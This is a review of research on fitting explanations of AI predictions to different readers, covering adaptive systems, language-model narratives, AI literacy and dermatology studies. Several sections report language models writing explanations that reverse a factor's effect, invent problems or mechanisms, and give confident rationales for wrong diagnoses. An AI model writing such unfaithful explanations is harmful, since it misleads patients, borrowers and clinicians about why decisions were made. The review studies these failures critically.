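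Mahya and Fürnkranz tested the method on five datasets, covering heart disease, hepatitis, bank marketing, water quality and income. Tailoring lowered the rules' predictive accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points. They used ChatGPT to generate the weights for two imaginary readers, who for the heart-disease data were an experienced cardiologist and a patient with no medical training. They then scored each explanation by how closely its terms matched each reader's weights, but did not have people read the explanations.

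On every dataset, each imaginary reader's score was highest with the explanation built for her, which is a crossover. But the method built the explanations using the same weights that were used for scoring, so this result mainly confirms that the program works as intended. It can't show that a cardiologist or a patient would understand the model better.

For heart disease, the average published score for the two readers was 0.28 with the original rules and 0.49 when each got her own version. If both had read the version for the reader who prefers broad terms, the average would have been 0.45. Across the five datasets, tailored explanations beat the original rules by 0.19 to 0.39, but the best single version for both readers by only 0.01 to 0.08. Most of the improvement came from replacing the original rules with terms that suited both readers better.

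### Choosing by role

Role-based selection gives people different types of explanation according to their relationship to the system, whereas the methods described so far adjust a single explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced AI Explainability 360, a free collection of explanation software from IBM, and a decision tree for choosing among its methods. The tree's questions include whether the explanation should cover one prediction or the whole model, and whether it should use features or example cases.

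For a bank's loan model, the tree leads to a different kind of explanation for each of three readers. A loan officer checking a recommendation to approve sees similar applicants who also got loans. A rejected applicant sees which facts about him would have to change for the loan to be approved. An executive who wants to know whether the model is generally sensible sees a simpler model that approximates it. Arya and colleagues note that, in practice, a data scientist would usually make these choices for all three.

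Choosing explanations by role makes the most sense when people need answers to different questions. A list of similar approved applicants won't tell the rejected applicant what to change, however well he understands it. But this doesn't show that the tree picks the best explanation for each question. Two years later, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, reported more than 26,000 downloads and several successful projects, but no comparison of matched and mismatched roles. In one project, experts at a large company judged about 80% of the explanations for misclassified customer complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME. This suggests the new method suited those experts better, but no other group took part.

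Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, divide people into four roles and match each to suitable methods and formats:

| Role | Knowledge of the subject | Technical knowledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as engineers | Low | High | Find and fix faults |
| Operators, such as doctors | High | Low | Make decisions |
| Validators, such as auditors | Medium | Medium | Check fairness and compliance |
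| Subjects, such as patients | Low | Low | Understand or contest a decision |

Their main example is a doctor using a model that predicts whether a patient with heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days. They choose SHAP scores and suggest displaying them as a ranked bar chart. Their table of methods matches SHAP to developers and validators, so the chart is meant to make the scores suitable for a doctor. Arya and colleagues instead suggest showing similar past cases to a doctor considering a diagnosis. The clinicians in Hou and Wang's survey ranked similar cases last for clinical use, though that was only a preference. The choice of explanation may depend on the decision as much as on the reader's profession.

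Dhar and colleagues describe their matches as starting points and note that a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor may differ in how much they trust automation and how much time they have. They also warn that developers tend to get detailed explanations while the people a decision affects get vague ones. A designer may call a patient's version "accessible" when it leaves out what the patient would need to object to the decision.

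A person's role can also determine what they are allowed to know. *SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that explains the behaviour of automated homes and offices. It follows a table of rules that cover the person's role, technical knowledge and current activity, and how often the same event has puzzled them before. In one example, an office television mutes itself because Bob has set it to do so during nearby meetings. Bob is told that a meeting is under way and the television was on. His colleague Alice is also told what his rule is. Dana, a visitor, is told only that Bob set a rule and that it has taken effect. All three have the same technical level, and Dana is told less because she is a guest and Bob would rather not share the details. The system explains hand-written rules rather than machine-learning recommendations. Sadeghi and colleagues tested whether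 it worked in their laboratory and left studies with users for later.

### When the reader's level or the rule is wrong

All of these methods need someone to supply facts about the reader. Wallis and Shortliffe's users rate themselves, TAILOR receives a list of what the reader knows, and Mahya and Fürnkranz assume the weights are available. Role-based systems often rely on a job title. Paris suggested that a program might infer expertise from the questions people ask, though TAILOR did not do this. Someone who asks whether a disk drive has three bearings probably knows more than someone who asks what a tape recorder is, and someone who asks the same question twice may not have understood the answer.

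Mistakes about the reader can matter even when they are small. The kidney-stone ratings make it possible to work out what Wallis and Shortliffe's rule would show at levels they did not illustrate for the full chain:

| Expertise | Steps shown between the glands and the stones |
|---|---|
| 1 | Bone breakdown, high blood calcium, calcium in the urine, calcium-based stones |
| 3 | High blood calcium |
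| 6 | Osteoclasts, bone breakdown, high blood calcium, calcium in the urine |
| 7 | Cyclic AMP, osteoclasts, calcium in the urine |
| 10 | None |

If a user rates herself 7 instead of 6, the explanation omits high blood calcium, the most important step in the chain, and goes straight from bone cells to urine.

Even if users rated themselves accurately, the rule would still give beginners more technical detail than more knowledgeable readers, although it was meant to protect them from it. A complete beginner gets four intermediate steps, while someone at level 3 gets one. This happens because the importance test compares each concept with the user's expertise, so almost everything counts as important for a beginner, including calcium in the urine, which has a complexity of 7.

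The rule and the ratings are explicit, so a designer can find such faults before anyone reads an explanation. If a language model rewrites the explanations instead, nobody has to rate every concept by hand, but the designer has no table of ratings to check. Even a rule that works as intended can be based on a wrong idea of what beginners need. To find out whether beginners do better with a one-step or a four-step explanation, researchers would have to give them both versions and test what they understood.

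## How do learning systems and language models fit an explanation to a reader?

Rule-based methods need people to describe the reader and decide what she should see. Software can learn to do both. Some systems estimate a reader's traits from her behaviour, and others learn which explanations work for her without describing her. A language model can then write the text, so nobody has to prepare every version in advance.

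### The adaptive loop

Conati and colleagues describe adaptive systems as running in a loop. The software records what the reader does, updates its user model, chooses an explanation to match, and then repeats the process with the reader's response. In the hospital example, a nurse might open the full list of scores behind several alerts in a row. The software would raise its estimate of how likely she is to want numbers and include the scores in her next alert. If she scrolled past them, it would lower the estimate.

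*TraceMind* (2026), a paper on writing with a language model, notes that ordinary software can already record scrolling, pauses and edits, but that these are ambiguous evidence of what a user is thinking. A nurse who leaves an alert open for a minute may be studying it or may have gone to help a patient. A loop can also make an early mistake permanent. If the software wrongly infers that she doesn't want the scores and stops offering them, she can no longer show that she does by opening them.

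### Inferring traits from clicks and eye movements

Conati's group at the University of British Columbia worked with a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint problems. The program gives hints to students who seem not to be learning, and students can ask why they got a hint. An earlier experiment had linked their responses to these explanations with three traits: reading proficiency, conscientiousness (a tendency to follow rules and instructions) and need for cognition (a tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking). The researchers had measured these traits with tests and questionnaires, but a working system can't always ask people to complete them, so the group trained models to predict the traits from behaviour.

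In preliminary results, Conati and colleagues classified students' reading proficiency with 68% accuracy from 30 seconds of eye-tracking data. They classified conscientiousness with 85% accuracy from about two minutes of logged actions, in sessions that usually lasted more than 15 minutes. Combining the eye-tracking and action data did not help. Graham, in *Classifying long-term traits from action and eye-tracking data for personalized XAI*, also predicted need for cognition and found that models could beat simple baselines early in a session.

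In the earlier example of novices and experts, raising sorting accuracy from 68% to 85% would increase the gain over the best single text from 0.1 to 1.4 points. Perfect sorting gained 2.5 points.

Millecamp, Conati and Verbert (2021), in *Classifeye*, had less success with 30 people making playlists in a music recommender. They divided the participants into high and low groups on each of three traits and tried five kinds of classifier to predict the groups from eye-tracking data. The best classifier for need for cognition averaged 59% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and reached 67% only with data from the first 90% of the task. For openness to new experiences, accuracy was 66% after the first 30% of the task and then fell. No classifier beat guessing for musical expertise, the closest of the three traits to domain expertise.

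With 30 people, 67% means 20 correct answers, and coin flips would do at least that well about one time in 20. The study tested five classifiers at three stages for each of three traits, so there were many chances to get such a result by luck. Millecamp and colleagues themselves considered the accuracy for openness too low for adapting explanations.

### Learning from likes and mistakes

Correctly guessing a reader's trait doesn't settle which explanation to give. Li, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Exploring Personality-Driven Personalization in XAI*, trained a model to predict from a personality test whether someone would prefer decision trees, text or factor graphs, and tried it on six people playing a navigation game. But a reader may do badly with the format she prefers. Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*,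 recorded each person's preferences and performance separately.

Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, the software suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a feature map (a type of heat map) or a decision tree (a branching chart of true-or-false tests). About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned to recognise the signs, such as an irrelevant mention of the weather. After choosing a direction, they said whether they wanted to see that type of explanation again.

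The software counts the likes and dislikes for each format, and separately the correct and wrong turns. It converts each set of counts into penalties:

> Penalty = (negative × total ÷ positive) ÷ (number of formats with at least one negative)

Dislikes and wrong turns count heavily because pilot studies suggested that they were rarer and more meaningful than positive responses. The software then makes each format's chance of selection proportional to e^(−penalty). It calculates one set of chances from likes and dislikes, to reflect preference, and another from turns, to reflect performance.

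To weigh the two, a neural network predicts which way the driver will turn, using the car's position, the goal, the nearest roadblock and what it has learned about this driver. If it expects the correct turn, the weight λ is the probability it gives to that turn. If it expects a wrong turn, λ is one minus the probability of that wrong turn. The final chance of each format is:

> λ × chance by preference + (1 − λ) × chance by performance

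The table works through an invented driver who has seen each format four times.

| | Language | Feature map | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes / dislikes | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| Penalty for dislikes | 1.33 | 0.44 | 4.00 |
| Chance by preference | 29% | 69% | 2% |
| Correct / wrong turns | 4 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Penalty for wrong turns | 0 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Chance by performance | 61% | 8% | 31% |
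| Final chance if the network is 90% sure of a correct turn | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| Final chance if it is 90% sure of a wrong turn | 57% | 14% | 28% |

This driver likes feature maps but makes the most mistakes with them. The software will probably show her a map when she is likely to turn correctly anyway, and a sentence when she is likely to make a mistake. Because the final choice is random, the software still tries all three formats now and then, which helps it correct early misjudgements.

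The published formulas don't handle every case well. They divide by zero if a format has no positive responses. When the network has low confidence, they can also give preference more weight even though a mistake has become more likely. If the network gives the correct turn a 40% chance and the other two turns less, λ is 0.4. If it gives a wrong turn 40% and the correct one 35%, λ rises to 0.6. Setting λ to the probability of the correct turn in every case would fix the weighting.

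Silva and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, and the software chose only the format. The software also needed the correct turn to count mistakes, whereas a hospital can't know, when an alert appears, whether the patient will need intensive care. Drivers accepted wrong advice less often when the software chose the format than when it was chosen at random, but the software's choices did no detectably better than giving everyone explanations in sentences.

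### Writing explanations with a language model

A language model can change an explanation's content and wording as well as its format. The usual method starts with a feature attribution. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) give the language model a prompt that describes the data, explains what SHAP values mean, and lists the person's details next to typical values for people who were accepted. The prompt also gives the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores and sets rules for content and style. To tailor the text, a designer adds a description of the reader to the prompt.

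For the hospital patient, the prompt would contain the 41% estimate, the 12% average, and the five readings with their scores. It could end with the instruction "Write two sentences for a newly qualified nurse who knows vital signs but has never studied statistics." A good result would be:

> The model puts this patient's risk of intensive care within 24 hours at 41%, compared with an average of 12%. High lactate and fast breathing raised the estimate most, and a normal oxygen level lowered it slightly.

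Changing the last instruction produces a text for a different reader, but someone still has to decide what the instruction should ask for.

Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) automate that decision in *Mind the Prompt*. Their system, COMPASS, explains work plans for teams of robots and people, such as which robot should prepare a building's foundations. Planning software, not a model trained on past cases, produces the plans, but the same approach could apply to a prediction. COMPASS has three reader profiles: AI experts, experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. Its prompt has blanks for the level of detail (long or short), the tone (technical or casual) and the format (numbered steps, a paragraph or bullet points).

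The loop begins when someone asks for an explanation. COMPASS looks up her profile and takes a prediction of her current attention and understanding. It then fills the blanks with the options she is most likely to accept and sends the prompt to a language model. She accepts or rejects the result, and COMPASS updates its estimate for each option:

> Estimated acceptance = (accepted + 1) ÷ (accepted + rejected + 2)

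An option that doesn't suit the reader's current state gets a lower value. Because COMPASS can't observe that state directly, it weights each possible state by its probability. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

In a demonstration on the construction plan, COMPASS first gives an AI expert a detailed, technical paragraph. Experts have accepted paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times, for an estimated acceptance rate of 77%. When the counts reach 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, the estimate falls to 38% and COMPASS switches to numbered steps. It pools feedback by profile, so her explanation changed because of what other experts rejected. At the end of a long day, COMPASS predicts that her attention is low and gives her short bullet points, still in technical language. Vázquez and colleagues assumed that an attention predictor would be available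 and did not build one, and eye-tracking classification results suggest that a good one may be hard to get.

Readers don't always recognize the level of detail or the audience that the prompt specified. Of 19 people who received a construction explanation written "in high detail", 12 described it as a summary. In a separate test, five academics with a computer science background read 72 explanations and tried to identify the intended reader of each. They were right in 49.8% of judgments for a construction plan and 62.4% for a farming plan, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three profiles. They did worst on explanations for non-experts, correctly identifying 36.7% of them for the construction plan and 23.3% for the farming plan.

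One possible reason is that the test paired every profile with every combination of settings, so some explanations for non-experts were long and technical. The test also measured whether the tailoring was noticeable, not whether it was useful. A non-expert might understand her version even if a computer scientist couldn't tell who it was for.

### How rewriting can change the reasons

Suppose the prompt for the hospital patient asks for one simple sentence for his daughter, and the language model writes:

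> Your father will need intensive care because an infection is making him breathe fast and has lowered his oxygen.

The sentence is easy to follow but would mislead her badly. The estimate was 41%, far from certain. Infection was not among the inputs. The patient's normal oxygen level, 97%, reduced the estimate.

Simple texts can also leave out an interaction, an effect that depends on two inputs together. Suppose the model adds 6 percentage points to the risk only when lactate and breathing rate are both high. If the baseline is a patient with neither, SHAP would credit 3 points to each. The text "high lactate raised the risk" would match these scores, but the nurse would not learn from it that the same lactate result matters less in a patient who is breathing normally. A language model that receives only the scores can't recover this information.

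Audits have found explanations that reverse the direction of a factor's effect. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a fluent explanation of why a loan was rated high-risk. The explanation attributed the rating to the borrower's age, income, home ownership and plan to start a venture, but age, income and the venture had each lowered the estimated risk. A borrower who trusted the explanation might try to change facts that were already helping.

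Van den Bulck and colleagues measured such errors on a larger scale. They had five language models each explain 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission, then compared the explanations with the SHAP scores. The table shows how often the explanations gave the right value for an input, the right direction (whether it helped or hurt), and the right rank in importance.

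| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Each text covers three main inputs. If errors of direction were independent, about one in 25 Claude texts and almost two in three GPT-4o mini texts would contain at least one. Newer models may do better, but a company that needs millions of explanations might choose cheap models like the ones in the table.

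Most of the errors made the decision sound more reasonable than it was. In 86% of the errors of direction, the text presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason against them. In the promotion data, having one to five years of work experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, and its texts linked longer experience to stability and commitment. When a student's three main inputs all pointed towards passing, some models produced texts describing a problem the student didn't have. One text for students who had never failed a class read "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

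Information about the reader can introduce further errors, a particular risk for tailoring. In this experiment the reader was the person the decision affected, and the researchers varied whether the prompt included details such as sex, race or health. They stated in the prompt that the predictive models had not used these details. When the prompt included a student's poor health, GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 44% of explanations for those students, up from 2%, and nearly half of all its mentions of health claimed that it affected the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often assured law school applicants, especially those who were not white, that race had played no part. These assurances took up some of the 250-word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important inputs when the prompt included their race, and 28.0% when it didn't.

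### Checking the text against the scores

An automatic check can catch many of these errors. In He and Martens's *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model writes the explanation, and a checker extracts the rank, direction and value that the text gives for each input. Code then compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches, and the model revises the text. Code suits this comparison because language models are worse at verifying numbers than at judging overall quality, according to research cited in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026).

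With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing both jobs, the number of unfaithful texts fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The starting texts were the worst of four batches from an older model, so there was plenty of room for improvement. When He and Martens added a step that made the text flow better, ranking accuracy fell on four of the five datasets. Editing for readability can undo the corrections, so the check has to come after the last edit.

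The checker itself sometimes reported errors in correct texts, and He and Martens reduced these false alarms by having five language models vote on what a text said. Van den Bulck and colleagues read 100 of their checker's extractions themselves and found 94 fully correct.

A text can also leave out too much. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, measures how much of the total SHAP weight belongs to inputs the text mentions. It reports 94.2% for its own explanations. In the hospital example, the five scores add up to 0.35 if we ignore their signs. A text that mentions only lactate and breathing rate covers 0.23 of that, or 66%. This may be enough for the patient but too little for the data scientist, so each kind of reader would need a different minimum.

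Other errors are harder to catch this way. A comparison with the SHAP table can confirm that the text gives the probability as 41%, but if the next sentence treats intensive care as inevitable, the comparison won't catch it. It can flag an input that isn't in the table, but it may miss an invented mechanism, such as an infection that explains the fast breathing, because the mechanism may not look like an input. A designer could ask a person or another model to mark every causal claim and every expression of certainty, and remove those that the predictive model doesn't support. Even then, the text would be only as faithful to the predictive model as the SHAP scores are.

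Vague texts pass the test of values too easily because He and Martens count a missing value as correct. For example, "he has had 12 absences" can fail the test, but "he has had many absences" can't. Texts for laypeople tend to contain fewer numbers and could score better for that reason alone. Neither experiment compared texts for experts with texts for laypeople, so we don't know which contain more errors. To find out, researchers would have to generate both from the same scores and have people check the claims that the automatic test skips.

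## Does AI knowledge or education change how people read explanations?

People who know how AI works read explanations differently from people who don't. Their knowledge helps in some ways, but it also leads them to make mistakes that people without it don't. In studies comparing several explanations, the same one has often been best for both groups.

### What people read into numbers and plain language

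*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 US students on a university AI course with 83 US crowd workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave a reason for each move in conversational English. Another only announced the move, as in "I will move right". The third displayed unlabelled numbers, its estimates of how much reward each possible move would eventually bring. All three robots chose the move with the highest estimate, but the numbers don't show why one move is better than another.

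Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, and the robot that gave reasons did best overall. The students preferred it to both of the others on every quality. The untrained group preferred it to the numbers on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear favourite, and to the announcements only on friendliness. The two groups differed more over the other two robots:

| Quality | Students' choice between announcements and numbers | Untrained group's choice |
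|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Announcements | Announcements |
| Inspires confidence | No clear preference | Announcements |
| Intelligent | Numbers | No clear preference |
| Friendly | Announcements | Announcements |
| Deserves a second chance after failing | No clear preference | Announcements |

Neither group clearly preferred another robot to the one that gave reasons, so this is not a crossover interaction that would justify tailoring. A designer who could offer all three explanations could give everyone the one with reasons.

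The written comments show that both groups trusted the numbers too much, but for different reasons. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but thought they made the robot look more intelligent. Many took them as a sign that this robot was using an algorithm, although all three robots used the same one. Others expected to be able to use the numbers to find faults, even though they couldn't yet make sense of them. A few students worked out roughly what the numbers were. Some people in the untrained group were impressed because the numbers were obscure. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

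The plain announcements reassured untrained people because the robot did what it said it would, while some students didn't see them as explanations. Both groups liked the chatty robot partly for its personality (one of its lines was "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!"). But Ehsan and colleagues had trained its language system to produce reasons that a person might plausibly give, so its high rankings don't show that those reasons matched how the robot actually chose its actions.

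The study measured participants' impressions of the explanations but did not test how well they understood them. Ehsan and colleagues checked that the groups were similar in age and education, but students and crowd workers may differ in other ways, such as how comfortable they are with numbers.

### Noticing what an explanation leaves out

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people can tell what an explanation doesn't cover. They showed 200 people in the UK four explanations of a model that estimates the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, participants judged two claims as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the claims true or false.

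For example, a bar chart showed how heavily the model relied on each measurement overall. Participants could use it to check the claim that glucose was the most important factor, but not whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show the direction of each measurement's effect.

| Explanation | Correct on the claim it could settle |
|---|---|
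| Map of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself, as a diagram or formula | 50% |

On the claims that the explanations could not settle, people scored highest with counterfactuals, at 39%, compared with 33% for random guessing. They were more likely to read too much into the map and the bar chart than into the counterfactual, although they understood the map and the chart better. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't.

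Better-educated people did better on both kinds of claim, but only slightly better on the unanswerable ones. Each step up a five-level education scale, from no high-school diploma to a postgraduate degree, was associated with 0.17 more correct answers out of four. People with a STEM background averaged 2.74 out of 4 on the answerable claims, compared with 2.46 for everyone else, but they were not reliably better at noticing when information was missing.

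Scores on the answerable claims rose with education among people without a technical background but fell with education among those with one. This interaction doesn't support tailoring, because it is between two facts about the reader and doesn't indicate which explanation to use. The pattern may also be unreliable, since only 61 people had a technical background. Xuan and colleagues added up each person's scores across all four explanations, so their analysis of education can't reveal a crossover, only that better-educated people did better overall.

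Xuan and colleagues suggest the most direct remedy, which could help all users: stating an explanation's limits. The bar chart, for example, might include the note "This chart does not show whether a high value raises or lowers your risk." The researchers did not test whether such notes work.

### Self-rated knowledge and tested knowledge

Many studies measure AI literacy by asking people how much they know. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, asked 410 human-resources managers in Germany to rate themselves on statements such as "I can describe the concept of explainable AI". The managers looked at a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without an explanation and then with one of three explanations, and answered five factual questions about it each time. The table gives the average number of correct answers without and with an explanation.

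| Explanation | Low self-rated literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| What would change the result | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| General ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

In the first row, high-literacy managers scored higher with the list of features than with no explanation, while low-literacy managers scored slightly lower. The low-literacy managers' drop from 2.70 to 2.48 could easily be chance, and the high-literacy managers in that row started from an unusually low score. Among the three explanations, the list produced the highest scores at every level of literacy, so the company could give it to everyone if it had to choose one. Hiding the list from low-literacy managers would have raised the overall average by only about 0.05 of a question.

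Explaining the ranking criteria lowered managers' scores at all three levels of self-rated AI literacy, yet managers with medium or high self-rated literacy liked the dashboard better with the criteria than without. In all three rows, the managers who rated their literacy highest also scored lowest before they saw an explanation. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence and recommend testing people's knowledge in future studies.

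Self-ratings of AI literacy are a poor substitute for a test. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan a self-rating questionnaire and a multiple-choice test on similar topics. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but scored poorly, and another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored well.

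If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, correlations this low mean that self-ratings would place only about 52% to 58% of people in the correct half of the group. In the earlier example of novices and experts, tailoring needed 67% accuracy to match the best single text. Tailoring based on those readers' ratings of their own AI knowledge would therefore do worse than giving everyone the plain text.

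General tests of AI literacy may not help much either. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) used one to study trust in an AI assistant that summarised and fact-checked online posts. Test scores affected only one of the ten relationships examined, the one between the number of functions the assistant had and the number people perceived. The study did not compare explanations. Test scores may also become outdated as people learn from explanations. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), people who received explanations of a self-driving car's decisions and could ask questions had a median literacy score of 68, compared with 64 for people who received no explanations. The overall effect of explanation type fell just short of significance.

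Testing whether readers understand the particular method behind a chart may be more useful. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Literacy*, showed 44 students scatterplots that used two methods to arrange wine samples. PCA combines several measurements into two new axes, while t-SNE places similar samples near each other but does not preserve longer distances. The students answered 97% of basic questions about reading a scatterplot correctly, but drew the right conclusions from the PCA and t-SNE plots only 58% and 57% of the time.

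Students who knew more about a method drew better conclusions from its plots, with correlations of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. They weren't faster, and with PCA they tended to take longer. The stronger correlation for PCA may mean that knowledgeable students do better with PCA and the rest with t-SNE, but the questions differed between the two plots, so the scores can't be used to decide which plot a student should get. Each knowledge test had only five questions, and the plots summarised data without explaining a recommendation.

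### Words or charts?

The clearest sign of a crossover comes from an experiment that changed only the explanation's format. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw the importance of each input as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

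When a participant's first choice was right and the AI was wrong, people without AI experience switched to the AI's answer most often with text explanations, 73.3% of the time. Experienced people switched only 36.9% of the time with text, but 59.0% of the time with bar charts, the format that misled them most often. To reduce overreliance, a designer choosing between these two formats would give text to experienced people and bar charts to everyone else.

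This evidence only weakly supports that decision. Spillner and colleagues found the pattern while exploring data they had collected for another purpose, and they did not test it statistically. Participants reported their own AI experience, which may be as unreliable as self-rated literacy. Many also hardly read the explanations. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanations in 44.8% of cases, and 87% of those who received an instruction hidden in an explanation missed it.

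Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice as well as rejecting wrong advice. Across all the formats, experienced people switched to wrong advice less often than inexperienced people (32.3% against 40.2%), but they also switched to right advice less often (47.1% against 51.0%). Some of their advantage in avoiding wrong advice therefore came from being more sceptical of advice in general. Nimmo and colleagues found no reliable effect of AI experience in their study of toxic-comment explanations.

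Studies of chart-reading skill have produced mixed results. In *Explaining with Examples* (2021), people who scored higher on a chart-reading test understood unfamiliar charts better, and accounting for their scores barely changed the effects of the different explanations. This suggests that good chart readers do better whichever explanation they see. But Xuan and colleagues found that people with higher scores on a four-question graph test did slightly worse on the claims that could be settled using an explanation, with a correlation of −0.20. Two of their four explanations were not ordinary graphs, which may be part of the reason.

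In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), even experts consulted about explanations under the EU's data-protection law found SHAP plots confusing, and one preferred written text. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) added text to SHAP charts and found that text written for the context improved laypeople's perceived understanding most. Experts noticed little difference between that text and a generic version. If the extra text doesn't slow experts down, systems can show it to everyone without first identifying who is a layperson.

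Improving a chart can make a large difference to how well people understand it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested six chart designs on 438 people, using the same seven loan scenarios. Most participants in the paper's studies were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. Comprehension scores averaged 39.0 with charts that showed the size and direction of each input's effect, and 23.5 with charts that left people to infer them. These averages don't rule out that some readers do better with the second kind of chart, but they give designers a good reason to replace an unclear chart before trying to tailor it. The model favoured men, and people who understood it better tended to trust it less, largely because they noticed the bias.

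## Do experts in the subject need different explanations from laypeople?

Someone who knows the subject can check a recommendation without knowing how AI works. A doctor who reads that a mole is probably melanoma can look at the mole and decide whether she agrees. A layperson is less able to check the diagnosis, so the explanation may influence him more. Most of the research on this difference comes from medicine.

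### Four kinds of output for skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with laypeople and another with doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

The 623 laypeople first took a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. They then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier, which was right on 10 of each person's 12 images, provided advice in one of four forms. Some saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short text from a language model. Everyone diagnosed each image twice, once with the advice and once without.

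The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task than the laypeople, so the two groups' scores are not directly comparable. The physicians' photographs covered 34 skin conditions, and they had to type in their three most likely diagnoses, while laypeople chose between two answers. The classifier was right in about 79% of the physicians' cases. Without its help, physicians put the correct disease first 11.5% of the time, and laypeople were right 69.7% of the time.

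The table shows how many percentage points each form of advice added to accuracy. For physicians, it counts only the first diagnosis on their list.

| Advice | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Laypeople, all images | Physicians, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
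| With language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

The four forms rank in opposite orders for laypeople and physicians in the last two columns. Laypeople gained most from the text and least from the bare prediction, and the reverse was true for physicians. This crossover interaction would justify tailoring if it were real, but the text's lead of 2.9 points among laypeople and the bare prediction's lead of 8.1 points among physicians could both be due to chance.

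There is stronger evidence that text made laypeople more likely to follow the classifier. The effects of right and wrong advice were 34.5 points apart with text and 23.2 points apart with the prediction alone, a statistically significant difference.

### Why the text persuaded laypeople

The researchers gave GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, each photograph along with the classifier's diagnosis, and asked it to explain the diagnosis to a layperson. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, so its explanation could not be a faithful account of that process. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V still gave reasons for it. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

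A layperson could look at the photograph, see some asymmetry, and conclude that the AI was right. Asymmetry was one of the signs in the tutorial, and the researchers had told GPT-4V to use the same checklist. People had therefore learned to recognise the reasons it gave, but perhaps not to judge how much those reasons mattered. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have sounded more confident because they had prompted the model to give only signs it was certain of.

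Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, text explanations still improved laypeople's accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images did, and by 11 or 12 points more than heat maps. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when they had text explanations.

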